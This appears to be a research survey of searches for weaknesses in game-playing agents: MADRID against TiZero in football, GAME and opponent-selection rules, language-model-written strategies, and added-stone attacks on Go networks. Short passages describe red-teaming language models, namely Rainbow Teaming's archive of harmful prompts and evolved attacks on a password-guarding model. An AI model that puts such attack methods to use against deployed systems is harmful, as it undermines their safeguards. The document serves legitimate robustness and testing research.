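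The level with an estimated regret of 1.75 is hard to explain by luck alone. If the true regret were 0, an estimate of 1.75 or more would occur at most about once in 200 attempts. Even that rate would require an unusual position where each team scores almost half the time and hardly any game ends goalless. It is more likely that TiZero made a real mistake and luck raised the estimate, so the true regret is large but below 1.75.

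Neither the paper nor Samvelyan's thesis reports new games from the stored levels, though these would have settled the matter with little computation. Fifty new games from each of the 160 levels in one archive would make 8,000 short games, while the search played at least 40,000. The new estimates would have no upward bias, because the search would not have used those games to select the levels. In the example above, their standard deviation would fall to 0.14.

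Another check would be to run MADRID with TiZero as its own reference policy. Any regret it found would be due to chance, and its average would show roughly how much to subtract from the regret in the other archives.

The evidence for some of the named weaknesses depends more on the scores than the evidence for others. A shot into one's own net is a mistake whatever the reference policy does, and constant sprinting is visible in the play itself. A blocked shot from a narrow angle is less clearly a mistake, since the same shot might go in next time. Judging mistakes of that kind requires average scores, and four games per match-up are too few for a reliable average.

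### Eleven names and an unknown number of causes

A full archive for one reference policy has 160 levels, which may represent fewer than 160 distinct weaknesses. Samvelyan and colleagues note that regret was mostly similar in neighbouring parts of the pitch, as one would expect if a single weakness spread over several cells. However, neighbouring positions could also involve different mistakes that produce similar regret.

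The variety in the results therefore comes largely from the people who watched the games. They named the weaknesses they saw in the highest-ranking levels, and the names overlap. Constant sprinting causes both the poor shots and the trouble with slow opponents. Hesitating before a shot and failing to chase a loose ball might both come from a poor sense of when a chance exists. Poor defensive positioning, however, could cover several unrelated mistakes. The eleven named weaknesses could have more or fewer than eleven underlying causes.

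The paper also doesn't report how many levels show each weakness, so a developer can't tell the common faults from the rare ones. The list could also miss a mild weakness that appears all over the pitch, because the highest-ranking levels tend to be those where a mistake leads to a goal within seconds.

Interventions would give better evidence about causes. TiZero already blocks some actions, such as a sliding tackle while a teammate has the ball. A tester could use the same mechanism to stop players from sprinting just before a shot, then replay every stored level. If regret disappeared in 40 of them, those 40 would share a cause, and the rest would need another explanation.

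Levels can also be compared by which policies do well on them. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that distinguishes training environments by how they rank the same group of agents. Two environments that produce the same ranking probably pose the same challenge, however different they look. For football, this would mean playing each stored level with all 51 reference policies. Two levels with the ball at opposite ends of the pitch might favour exactly the same policies. MADRID's archive can't show whether they do, because it measures each level with only one reference policy.

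### Could these positions arise in a match?

MADRID's score does not favour arrangements of players that occur in football. A stored level might place an attacker alone behind the whole opposing team, a position that normal play may never reach. TiZero's developers could reasonably care less about such a level than about a mistake from a normal corner kick.

A game that starts from a level also lacks the earlier play that would have led to that position in a match. This matters because TiZero's network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, which Lin and colleagues included to help with long-term planning and with working out an opponent's strategy. The saved versions of TiZero have the same handicap, so the comparison with them is fair, but the simple bots may depend less on earlier play. Some of TiZero's hesitation could come from this missing history.

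Whether this matters depends on the weakness. The offside passes and the team running the wrong way may need an unusual arrangement of players, but the sprinting problems can arise in a normal match, because TiZero sprints throughout and an opponent can decide to walk. Of all the findings, the slow run looks the most useful to an opponent trying to win. Someone could test it by playing full matches from the kick-off with a simple bot that slows down whenever a defender approaches. Samvelyan and colleagues report no such matches.

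For the other weaknesses, a tester could start the search from positions saved from TiZero's real matches and allow only small changes. In Go, researchers have stayed close to real games by adding only one or two meaningless stones to a position. TiZero's lost matches would be a good source of positions, and if the named mistakes appear in those matches, they help explain the defeats.

A weakness in an unreachable position can still be informative. If TiZero passes to an offside player in a strange arrangement, it has probably learned when passes tend to work without learning the offside rule. That gap might also cause mistakes in reachable positions that nobody has tried yet. But this is a guess about how TiZero's knowledge generalises, and the archive alone can't confirm it.

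### What followed

Samvelyan's thesis repeats the football results without new experiments on TiZero. The original paper leaves further training on the levels that MADRID found to future work, and the thesis does not report any such training either. The experiment would be valuable for understanding TiZero's weaknesses as well as for fixing them. If training on the offside levels also fixed the hesitation in front of goal, the two weaknesses would probably have a common source. If TiZero improved on the stored levels but a second search found just as many new levels where it fails, the first archive would have captured only a small part of its weaknesses.

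The approach soon moved to language models with a method called Rainbow Teaming, which fills an archive with harmful prompts sorted by type of risk and style of attack. According to Samvelyan, the method has helped to test and improve Meta's Llama 3 models since version 3.1.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues use quality-diversity search to generate maps for testing multi-agent path finding algorithms, which must guide each agent to its destination without collisions. The maps show which patterns suit each algorithm, and where two algorithms differ in running time or success rate. As in MADRID, the search varies the environment, and comparing two algorithms on the same map helps show whether poor performance comes from a weak algorithm or a hard map.

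Anne and colleagues criticise MADRID and similar methods for searching only one side of a contest. The experimenter fixes the other side in advance, so the results cover only the opposition chosen. This criticism has less force when a tester has one finished policy, because the aim is to test that policy as it is. It applies better to the rest of the set-up. In football, Samvelyan and colleagues chose all 51 reference policies beforehand, and none adapted to TiZero during the search. An opponent that learned from each success might have developed the slow run into a complete way of playing, or found a weakness that no existing policy could reveal.

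## Populations of opponents evolved against each other

MADRID varies the starting position and keeps its reference policies fixed. Some other quality-diversity searches evolve the players instead, so each cell of the archive holds a different way of playing. If such a search targeted one trained agent, the agent's developers could use the archive to see many ways to beat it. Most quality-diversity searches in competitive games evolve only one side against fixed opponents, but a few evolve both sides against each other.

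A leading example is Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites (GAME). *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a battle game, a robot wrestling game and a card game. Self-play also produces many opponents, and some of those used to train the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar were trained only to exploit the others. But self-play uses its opponents to make one strong agent, while GAME's product is the whole collection.

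### How GAME alternates between two sides

GAME has two sides, Red and Blue. In each generation, one side evolves against fixed strategies from the other side, which Anne and colleagues call tasks. In the battle game, a run went as follows:

1. Draw 100 random Blue strategies as the first tasks.
2. Give each task its own archive, with room for 25 Red strategies.
3. Pick a task at random, create a new Red strategy by altering or combining stored ones, and play it against that task.
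4. Store the new strategy in the task's archive if it behaves differently enough from the others there, or if it scores higher than the stored strategy it most resembles. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 100,000 battles.
5. Pool the Red strategies from all the archives, sort them into 100 groups by behaviour, and take the highest-scoring one from each group.
6. Make these 100 Red strategies the tasks for the next generation, in which Blue evolves.

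Before Blue starts, the old Blue tasks play the new Red ones. The results go into the new archives, so Blue can build on its earlier strategies.

Each task needs a separate archive because a strategy's score depends on its opponent. A clumsy Red army can easily beat a Blue army that stands still, and a shared archive might keep the clumsy army instead of a skilled one that narrowly beat a strong opponent.

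### How CLIP measures a difference in behaviour

MADRID sorts levels by the position of the ball, a feature that people chose. GAME can describe behaviour without a hand-chosen feature. It records a video of each battle and passes five frames through CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns each frame into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures. The five lists together form a description of 2,560 numbers.

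GAME's archive holds a fixed number of reference behaviours, because a grid with 2,560 dimensions would have far too many cells. Each stored strategy belongs to the nearest reference. For example, if each behaviour were a single number, an archive with three places might have references at 1, 2 and 6, the closest two being 1 apart. A new behaviour at 9 is 3 away from its nearest reference, which is more than 1, so it becomes a reference and replaces the one at 2, which is more crowded than the one at 1. A new behaviour at 6.5 is only 0.5 away from the reference at 6, which is less than 1, so it has to compete on score with the strategy stored there. The references gradually spread out over the behaviours the game allows.

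A video shows both armies, so two videos can differ because of the opponent. This doesn't matter within one archive, where the opponent is always the same. But in step 5, GAME compares behaviours from different archives, so a Red strategy may look unusual only because it faced an unusual Blue one.

### What the generations produced

In the battle game Parabellum, each side has 160 units, such as archers and healers. All units on one side follow the same behaviour tree, a readable set of rules such as "attack the weakest archer in reach". Anne and colleagues ran GAME three times for 20 generations each and compared it with versions that each lacked one component.

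They rated the best strategies from every version by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more. The full version did significantly better than all the others except one that stored a single strategy per task. The single-strategy version varied most from run to run, and by the end it had almost stopped finding strategies that posed a new challenge. A version that ignored scores and kept strategies only for behaving differently found a slightly wider range of behaviours, but its strategies were weaker.

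Replacing CLIP with the units' positions, or with two hand-picked features, made the strategies less varied and lower in quality. The loss of variety is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anne and colleagues measured variety on a map made from CLIP's own output, and that map captured only 32% of the variation in behaviour. The Elo ratings, which measure quality, don't depend on that map.

Red and Blue developed a clear arms race in one of three runs. The share of Red strategies that attacked the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40% by generation 16, while the share of Blue strategies that healed archers rose from 1% to 30% by generation 17. Neither kind of strategy became common in the other two runs, so a tester who ran the search only once could easily have missed the arms race.

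Chance affects battles in Parabellum, but every battle used the same random seed. Anne and colleagues therefore replayed the final tournament of one run with a new seed. Individual scores changed, but the new Elo ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one. The MADRID results lack this kind of check.

In the wrestling game, soft robots evolved on a 5 × 5 grid compete to stay closer to the centre of an arena than their opponents. When Anne and colleagues sorted the robots from one run into five body types, all five had appeared in the first generation, and later generations mostly improved them. In the card game, a simulator of Hearthstone, GAME evolved decks for a simple fixed program to play. The decks improved with every generation. However, the program could not use card combinations, so the archive could only contain strategies that work without them, and at least 26 of the 30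 cards in each deck were minions.

### Which opponents to carry into the next generation

The 100 strategies chosen in step 5 determine what the other side learns to beat. If they all pose the same problem, the other side needs only one good answer. The original selection rule has two faults. It compares behaviours from battles against different opponents, and it favours strategies that earned high scores against easy opponents.

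The later paper by Anne and colleagues, *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, compares this rule, called Behaviour, with three others. Random picks stored strategies at random. The other two rules first play every stored strategy against every task of the current generation. Four stored strategies might get these scores against three tasks, where a score above 0.5 is a win:

| Stored strategy | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
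|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The Ranking rule orders each strategy's opponents from easiest to hardest and favors strategies with different orders. A and B both do best against X and worst against Z, so they pose the same kind of challenge, and the rule keeps A because its average is higher. C and D have different orders, so with room for three, Ranking keeps A, C and D. It can therefore keep a strategy that loses to every opponent, as D does, if its order is unusual. The Pareto rule prefers strategies that no other strategy equals or beats against every opponent. It takes A and C first, then B, which does better than D against all three opponents.

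Anne and colleagues tested the rules on Pong, on a chase between a cat and a mouse, and on a game in which two pursuers have five seconds to catch two evaders in a closed arena. Each run lasted ten generations with 50 tasks each, and each rule had 20 runs. The total number of games was the same for every rule, so Behaviour and Random could spend on the search what the other two spent on tournaments. At the end, each run's 50 final strategies played the final opponents from all runs. The main scores were:

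- Win rate: the share of opponents that the run's best strategy beats.
- Elo: where the run's highest-rated strategy ranks among all strategies, with 100% for the top.
- Robustness: the worst result of the run's most reliable strategy.
- Coverage: the share of all the kinds of challenge, grouped by order as in the example, that the run's strategies include.
- Expertise: the run's best answer to the opponent it handles worst. Above 0.5, it has a winning answer to every opponent.

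For the pursuers and evaders, the medians were as follows, with the range of the middle half of the runs in brackets:

| Rule and side | Win rate | Elo | Robustness | Coverage | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, pursuers | 48.0% (46.0–50.1) | 99.5% | 0.14 | 52% (47.5–56) | 0.58 |
| Pareto, pursuers | 45.2% (42.1–46.0) | 98.5% | 0.13 | 44% (40–48.5) | 0.48 |
| Behaviour, pursuers | 37.5% (36.2–41.2) | 89.1% | 0.13 | 54% (50–58) | 0.49 |
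| Random, pursuers | 41.5% (37.7–43.1) | 95.7% | 0.13 | 55% (54–60) | 0.49 |
| Ranking, evaders | 91.9% (91.0–92.4) | 99.3% | 0.12 | 55% (50–58) | 0.76 |
| Pareto, evaders | 90.9% (89.7–92.0) | 98.2% | 0.12 | 42% (37.5–46) | 0.58 |
| Behaviour, evaders | 90.6% (89.0–91.1) | 97.7% | 0.13 | 49% (47.5–56) | 0.56 |
| Random, evaders | 89.1% (88.3–90.2) | 94.7% | 0.12 | 56% (52–60) | 0.60 |

Ranking raised the pursuers' win rate well above Random's, but not their coverage. Pareto also raised the win rate somewhat, but its coverage was clearly lower than Random's on both sides. Win rate and coverage also conflicted for the left-hand player in Pong, where Ranking had a win rate of 59.8% (58.4–60.8) and a coverage of 40% (34–42), while Behaviour had 53.8% (52.7–54.8) and 54% (50–56). The two measures did not always conflict, since Ranking beat Behaviour on both for the cat.

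Coverage measures useful variety poorly, because a strategy that always loses can still fill a group. Expertise is better for a tester because it rewards variety only if the variety wins games. In the typical run with Ranking, the set included pursuers that could beat any pair of evaders in the tournament. With each of the other rules, at least one pair of evaders usually escaped every pursuer in the set.

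Anne and colleagues also counted the fewest opponents needed to defeat all 50 strategies in a set at least once, and the median was never above three. So even 50 strategies selected for variety had very few separate weaknesses, at least in these simple games with small neural networks. Fifty exploits of one agent probably also rely on only a few weaknesses, so it is worth counting how many repairs it takes to stop them all.

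### Language models that write the strategies

Random changes to a large program or neural network seldom improve it, so several groups have used language models to write new strategies. *Quality-Diversity Self-Play*, a 2024 workshop paper by Dharna, Lu and Clune, introduced the idea of combining this with an archive. The model receives some stored strategies and their results, and writes a new one as code. If the model classifies the strategy as novel, it enters the archive. Otherwise it competes with the stored program whose code is most similar. This method measures differences in code, but two very different programs can play alike.

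The workshop paper reports that searching with an archive produced better policies in a chase game than searching for quality alone or diversity alone. The full version, *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), found that the archive gave the best combination of quality and diversity, but the search for quality alone produced the highest-rated evader, and the differences between the best players were not statistically significant.

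Work from 2026 mostly uses such searches to find strong players. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolves programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each round runs MAP-Elites to find a program that beats the winners of earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the winners became better against unfamiliar opponents, but independent runs also became more alike in how they performed. Pressure to beat every opponent favours a few general strategies, so it works against a search for varied exploits.

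*DEI* extends this system by using four different language models that share their best programs. The four models filled 80.6% of the archive, compared with 63.0% for one model and 59.0% for four copies of one model with the same total number of calls. A tester who wants varied exploits may therefore gain more from using different models than from searching longer.

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolve code that plays three-against-three capture the flag. They add each new champion to the pool of opponents and give more weight to the hardest ones. Their best version won 61.7% of its games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34.2% for the best rival method. Scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so an archive that admits strategies after a handful of games may misjudge them. *Code-Space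 Response Oracles* (2026) also has a language model write strategies that counter a population of opponents, but it doesn't use an archive.

### Freezing one side

When a trained agent is frozen as Blue, GAME reduces to an ordinary MAP-Elites search for varied ways to beat that agent. It has one task, one archive and no next generation, so it needs no rules for choosing opponents. The behaviours are comparable because all the videos show the same opponent.

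Anne and colleagues ran one-sided searches of this kind as a baseline. In the card game, the search against one fixed deck filled 62% to 72% of the possible deck types, while GAME filled 27% to 38%. This was partly because the one-sided search could devote its whole archive to one opponent. Its best deck also did slightly better than GAME's against the fixed deck in seven of ten cases. GAME's decks were stronger against other opponents, but someone testing a single agent wants the search to overfit to that agent.

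The Core War experiments lead to the same conclusion. Kumar and colleagues ran a separate one-round search against each of 294 programs written by people. Of the 294, 89.1% lost to at least one of the resulting programs, but each resulting program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. These figures show how many targets have a weakness the search can find, but not how many different weaknesses each target has.

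Against a strong target, every early opponent can lose heavily and get the same score, so the search has no basis for choosing among them. These experiments largely avoid this problem. The cat-and-mouse game gives a losing cat credit for coming close. In football, a tester could start from saved versions of TiZero, which already play well, and give credit for shots or ground gained.

It would also be harder to tell whether two exploits really differ, because opponents can't be ordered when there is only one. The tester could play each exploit against earlier or retrained versions of the target. If two exploits beat exactly the same versions, they probably depend on the same weakness, even if they look different on video.

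No published study appears to have used such an archive of whole opponents against a strong, published agent in a competitive game, although some researchers have evolved archives of attackers against trained cooperative teams. *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021) is an early attempt with a weaker target. It used MAP-Elites to adjust 11 weights in a game-playing program and scored each version by its win rate against one fixed tree-search program. Dharna and colleagues evolved attackers against seven fixed defences of a language model that guards a password. Their archives held attacks on the first six, but no attack beat the seventh, which combined several of the others.

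The nearest case in a commercial game is *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), which describes a search for easy ways to score in the ice hockey game NHL26. The method trains agents one after another, without an archive, and gives each no reward for strategies similar to earlier ones. An expert judged the results similar to exploits that human testers had found. But the method can't confirm that an exploit has been fixed, because chance strongly affects what each agent discovers and a new agent may miss an exploit that still exists.

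Computing time is probably one reason why nobody has tried this on an agent like TiZero. A single generation of GAME in Parabellum takes 100,000 short battles. A MADRID run of at least 40,000 football games, each under 13 seconds long, took 8.5 days. A full match is more than 20 times as long, so 100,000 of them would take months at that speed.

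## Go positions with one or two meaningless stones added

MADRID starts from random arrangements of footballers, many of which would never arise in a match, but a search for weaknesses in Go programs can stay much closer to real play. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference. They looked for cases where a strong Go program misjudged who was winning or chose a losing move. They found at least one such case in most of the games they tried, although the programs were using little or no search.

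In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### What counts as a small change

The idea comes from adversarial examples in image recognition. These are photographs altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a neural network misidentifies an object it recognised before. Go has no such invisible change, because a point on the board is either empty or occupied, and one stone in the right place can decide a game. Lan and colleagues therefore define a small change by its effect on the game.

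This requires a judge that is normally stronger than the target policy. The judge, which they call the examiner, is KataGo with 800 visits per move. It estimates the chance $V(s)$, from 0 to 1, that the player to move wins from position $s$. An added stone is meaningless if it changes this estimate by at most 0.1 while the same player remains to move:

$$|V(s) - V(s + a)| \le 0.1$$

Here $s + a$ is the position with the extra stone $a$. A meaningless stone is worth about as much as a pass.

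The attack first tries adding a single stone, with the other side passing. If that fails, it adds one black stone and one white stone, each meaningless by itself. The estimate for the whole altered position must also stay within 0.1 of the original. The stones must lie in settled territory, meaning points that KataGo assigns to one side with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. A stone there usually wastes a turn, which a person can quickly confirm.

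That last point matters because Lan and colleagues want mistakes that a much weaker player, called the verifier, can recognise. In Go, the verifiers were amateurs who checked a sample of the results afterwards, since no person could check hundreds of thousands of positions during the search.

### Wrong values and wrong moves

The search looks for two kinds of failure. One is a value attack, which succeeds if the target's and examiner's estimates of the win rate are within 0.15 of each other in the original position but differ by at least a chosen threshold in the altered one. Most experiments used a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7.

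A policy attack concerns the move the target chooses. By the examiner's estimate, the target's move in the original position must lower its win rate by at most 0.15, and its move in the altered position must lower it by at least the threshold. This drop is a one-move version of regret, estimated by the examiner rather than measured by playing out games. To make the mistake easier for a person to confirm, the original move must also still be good after the change, and the new move must have been bad before it.

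The examiner also relies on a neural network, so the added stones might mislead it too. Lan and colleagues reduce this risk with a hint. They take the examiner's best move $a^*$ from the original position, play it in the altered position $s'$, and have the examiner evaluate the result from the opponent's side. The estimate for the altered position becomes

$$\max\big(V(s'),\; 1 - V(s' + a^*)\big)$$

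If the examiner first rates the altered position at 0.40 but gives the opponent a win rate of only 0.08 after the hinted move, the player to move must have had at least 0.92, so the method uses 0.92. With the hint, KataGo can serve as the examiner even when it is also the target. However, the hint can only raise an estimate, so it can't correct positions that the examiner overrates.

### Two ways to save computation

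A game has about 300 positions, with about 150 legal moves in each. After excluding added stones that matter and positions that are too hard to judge, Lan and colleagues still had about 600,000 altered positions per game. Examining them all with 800 visits each would take 480 million network evaluations.

The search first reduces computation by going through each game backwards, from the last position to the first. If a stone would still gain something late in the game, the area around it isn't settled yet, and it probably wasn't settled earlier either. Once the search has found that a stone matters, it can usually assume the same for all earlier positions. The pseudocode checks this assumption with a quick evaluation each time, and calls the full examiner only if the result contradicts what the search had recorded for that stone.

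The second saving discards most altered positions without calling the examiner at all. Let $v$ be the target's estimate, $V$ the examiner's, and $\eta$ the threshold. In a successful value attack, $v(s')$ is at least $\eta$ away from $V(s')$, and $V(s')$ is at most 0.1 away from $V(s)$. It follows that

$$|v(s') - V(s)| \ge \eta - 0.1$$

The examiner has already calculated $V(s)$ for the original position, so the test needs only a cheap evaluation by the target. With a threshold of 0.7, the target's new estimate must be at least 0.6 away from the examiner's old one. If the examiner gave the original position 0.90, three altered positions might turn out as follows:

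| Target's estimate after the change | Distance from 0.90 | Examiner's estimate after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | not needed | Discarded at once |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.88 | Discarded, since the error is only 0.63 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | Success, with an error of 0.72 |

This test removes more than 99% of the altered positions. For KataGo's network, the two shortcuts together made the search 80 to 232 times faster than checking everything.

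### Results for four programs

Lan and colleagues attacked the networks of four AlphaZero-style programs, without any search. They used 99 games from five collections, which included AlphaGo Zero's games against itself and the finals of professional tournaments. The search stopped at its first success in each game, so a success rate is the share of games with at least one failure. With a threshold of 0.7, the rates were:

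| Network | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two stones | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 86% | 94% | 55% | 82% |
| Leela Zero | 70% | 84% | 75% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 65% | 87% | 77% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 75% | 89% |

KataGo was the strongest of the four players and the hardest to trick into a bad move, but its value estimates were easier to mislead than those of Leela Zero, which it beats in more than 99% of games. Playing strength therefore doesn't guarantee robust estimates. Even with a threshold of 0.9, which requires an almost complete reversal, the attacks on KataGo succeeded in 62% of games for value and 48% for policy.

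The comparison may favour KataGo, because the examiner runs on KataGo's network. If that network makes an error that 800 visits don't correct, the examiner will probably make the same error, and the method will miss it. Another program that judges the position correctly would disagree with the examiner, and the method could count that as a failure.

Failures were rare among the altered positions, as they were among random football levels. In the policy attack with a threshold of 0.7, the search tried about 232,000 altered positions per game against KataGo.

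The attacks succeeded most often in close games and least often in games in which AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, beat human champions. Lan and colleagues suspected that one-sided games are easier to judge, and tested this by having KataGo play a smaller version of itself. When the smaller version had five visits per move, the one-stone policy attack failed in all 20 games. Success rates rose as the smaller version got more visits and the games became closer. This follows partly from the definition of a policy attack, because a player who is far ahead has few moves that would lose the game.

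### What search repairs

To see how far search protects a program, Lan and colleagues attacked KataGo at different numbers of visits, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's games against itself and a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the number of games, out of 19, in which the attack succeeded:

| KataGo's visits per move | Value attack, up to two stones | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two stones |
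|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 5 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| 25 | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| 50 | 11 | 4 | 13 |

At 50 visits, the value attack worked in 58% of games and the policy attack in 68%. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share of games in which KataGo plays a losing move, but in the detailed results 58% is the success rate of the value attack. Both percentages are rough because there were only 19 games. The policy attack's 13 successes out of 19 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from a little under 50% to about 85%.

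A few visits didn't help, and the one-stone policy attack worked slightly more often at 5 visits than against the network alone. The drop in attack success came between 25 and 50 visits. In the paper's main example, Black can kill a group of white stones by playing at E1, on the bottom edge, and KataGo with 50 visits does so. Lan and colleagues then add two meaningless stones, at B19 on the top edge and P1 on the bottom edge. KataGo now plays at E11, in the left half of the board, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1. After the change, its network assigns E1 too low a probability for a 50-visit search to find the move.

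### Whether amateurs could see the mistakes

Lan and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from all their experiments and showed them to three amateurs ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan. The players first judged whether the added stones were meaningless. They quickly agreed that they were in 90% of cases, and accepted the other 10% after longer thought and discussion.

In a second test, the players judged the bad moves from the policy attacks. They recognised all of the moves as mistakes when the target was a network without search, and 70% when it used search. Lan and colleagues say this is because search removes the crude errors and leaves the subtle ones. In one example against a program with 100 visits, the wrong move loses a group of white stones, but an amateur can't easily work out the consequences.

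The remaining 30% could also include errors by the examiner, because the search keeps positions where the examiner and the target disagree, regardless of which is wrong. Some levels in MADRID's archive may similarly owe their scores to luck. Re-examining the stored positions with many more visits would show whether the examiner or the target was wrong, but the paper reports no such check.

The players also saw the move that the target had chosen before the change, so they only had to compare two moves, which is much easier than finding the right one. The test supports the claim that an experienced amateur who sees both moves can usually tell which is better. It doesn't support the paper's description of the mistakes as obvious even to beginners, because a 2-kyu player is much stronger than a beginner.

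A second game, NoGo, provided a cleaner test. Players place stones as in Go, but captures are illegal and the first player without a legal move loses. The target was the network of an AlphaZero-style program, and the verifier was an older kind of search program that had lost all of its 1,000 games against that network. In 10 of 20 games, Lan and colleagues found a position where the network made a serious mistake that the weaker program could confirm, much as simple bots exposed TiZero's mistakes in football.

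### Reliance on the last move

Lan and colleagues noticed in their examples that the policy attacks often worked because the networks depended too much on the last move. An AlphaZero-style Go network receives more than the current board. AlphaGo Zero's network, for instance, receives the last eight positions, which show the order of the latest stones. This history is normally useful because a good move often answers the opponent's previous one. But the attack places its meaningless stones at the end of the game record, where they look like the latest moves. In the example above, the network finds E1 even without search if its input shows that White's last real move was at E3.

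This suggested a simple defence. For each position, the network evaluates the real order of moves and a second order in which earlier moves come last, and the program averages the two sets of move probabilities. With KataGo's network on the same 19 games, the defence cut the success rate of the one-stone policy attack from 84% to 58%. It cut that of the attack with up to two stones from 100% to 89%, so 17 of the 19 games still contained a failure. Averaging reduces the last move's influence but does not remove it, so the remaining failures may have the same cause or a different one.

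Wang and colleagues criticise the attack for a related reason. The target is the player to move in the altered position, and the game record now implies that it wasted its previous turn by passing or placing a meaningless stone, which a strong program would hardly ever do. They add that an attacker who could force the target to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

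This objection is convincing for real games, because an opponent can place a pointless stone at any time but can't make the target waste a turn as well. The same board might still arise through a more natural order of moves, but the network would then receive a different history and might find the right move. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a game towards the positions they find, and suggest training an opponent to do so. They think Wang and colleagues' opponent had not yet achieved this, because its early version won only under an unusual scoring rule.

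### Why the attack used so few visits

KataGo is already a very strong player with a small budget of 50 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate the strength of a 2022 KataGo network on a public rating list where the best human had 3,845 points. Their estimates are about 2,740 points without search, which is the level of a weak professional, about 3,060 with 8 visits and about 4,500 with 512. Since the rating rises by a similar amount each time the visits double, 50 visits would give roughly 3,700, which is just below the best human and about top professional strength. Most of the results, however, are for networks without any search.

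Serious games use much more search. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, played a match against KataGo, starting with a two-stone advantage. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), KataGo ran on four graphics cards with 20 seconds per move, enough time for far more than 50 visits.

The method also takes much more computation against such a target. At 50 visits, the policy attack evaluated about 90,000 positions per game with the target and called the examiner about 42,000 times, for a total of about 38 million network evaluations. The quick test saves computation only if the target needs much less of it than the examiner. If the target used 10,000 visits, it alone would need about 900 million evaluations per game, and the examiner would have to be even stronger than the target. The steep drop between 25 and 50 visits also suggests that successes would be much rarer,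 although Lan and colleagues did not measure how quickly they disappear.

### Many examples, perhaps few weaknesses

The tests of the four networks at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 produced about 1,500 successes, all from the same 99 games. A game that yields a failure at 0.7 counts again at 0.5, possibly with the same position. The search has no archive and no rule that favours variety. Because it runs backwards through each game and stops at the first success, it returns the latest failure it can find and may miss weaknesses that appear only in the opening.

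Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gives a reason to suspect that many such examples share a cause. He studied AlphaZero-style agents in simple games where the correct result of an endgame position is known. To reach unfamiliar positions, he made a trained agent play against itself and always take the move it rated worst. He ran 100,000 games of 4 × 4 noughts and crosses and 100,000 of Connect Four, and found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in the former and 52,768 in the latter. Three separately trained agents all misjudged the noughts and crosses positions, so the errors did not come from one unlucky training run.

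In ordinary noughts and crosses, where Grupen could check every position, the errors were largest in positions that the agent had rarely or never seen in training. He then changed the training so that the agent sometimes chose moves by its value estimates and also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions that it judged inconsistently. The average squared error on the collected positions, which can be at most 4, fell from 2.63 to 1.20 in the larger noughts and crosses and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. Since these two general changes removed about half the error across tens of thousands of positions, the positions can't each represent a separate weakness.

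Go programs do have weaknesses of clearly different kinds, however. Wang and colleagues list several that players and developers already knew about:

- Ladders are long diagonal chases whose outcome depends on stones at the far side of the board. Many programs misread them, and KataGo's developers solved the problem with a hand-written routine that feeds the answer to the network.
- Very large groups in unusual situations can confuse a program about whether the next move captures them.
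- Some complicated openings require one unusual move, which KataGo learned only after its developers added many variations to its training.

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black can always win by answering each threat in the obvious way. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time, probably because Black must answer a long sequence of threats without a mistake. Reliance on the last move doesn't obviously explain that failure.

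Other positions are hard for experienced players too. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes one such problem, in which a player must let some stones be captured in order to capture in return. An AlphaZero-style network gets the value of some positions in it backwards. Lan and colleagues call such cases blind spots and exclude them from their definition, because a weaker player could not point out the mistake.

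Someone could count the causes behind their own examples by moving the added stones to an earlier point in each game record and seeing which failures disappear. They could also give each altered position to all four programs. If a position that misleads KataGo also misleads Leela Zero, the cause probably lies in how both programs learned rather than in one particular network. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) describes a similar test outside Go, in which agents start from states that a search found by attacking other agents.

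Lan and colleagues suggest using their examples as training data, which would provide a third check. If training on the failures from half the games also removed those in the other half, most of the failures would share a cause. But the repair might not last. After KataGo's developers had trained it on examples of one weakness, Tseng and colleagues were still able to exploit a different one.

### Newer Go networks

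No published study appears to have repeated the added-stones test on a current Go network. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) mentions the work but sets it aside as domain-specific. The territory rule is domain-specific, but the NoGo experiment worked without it.

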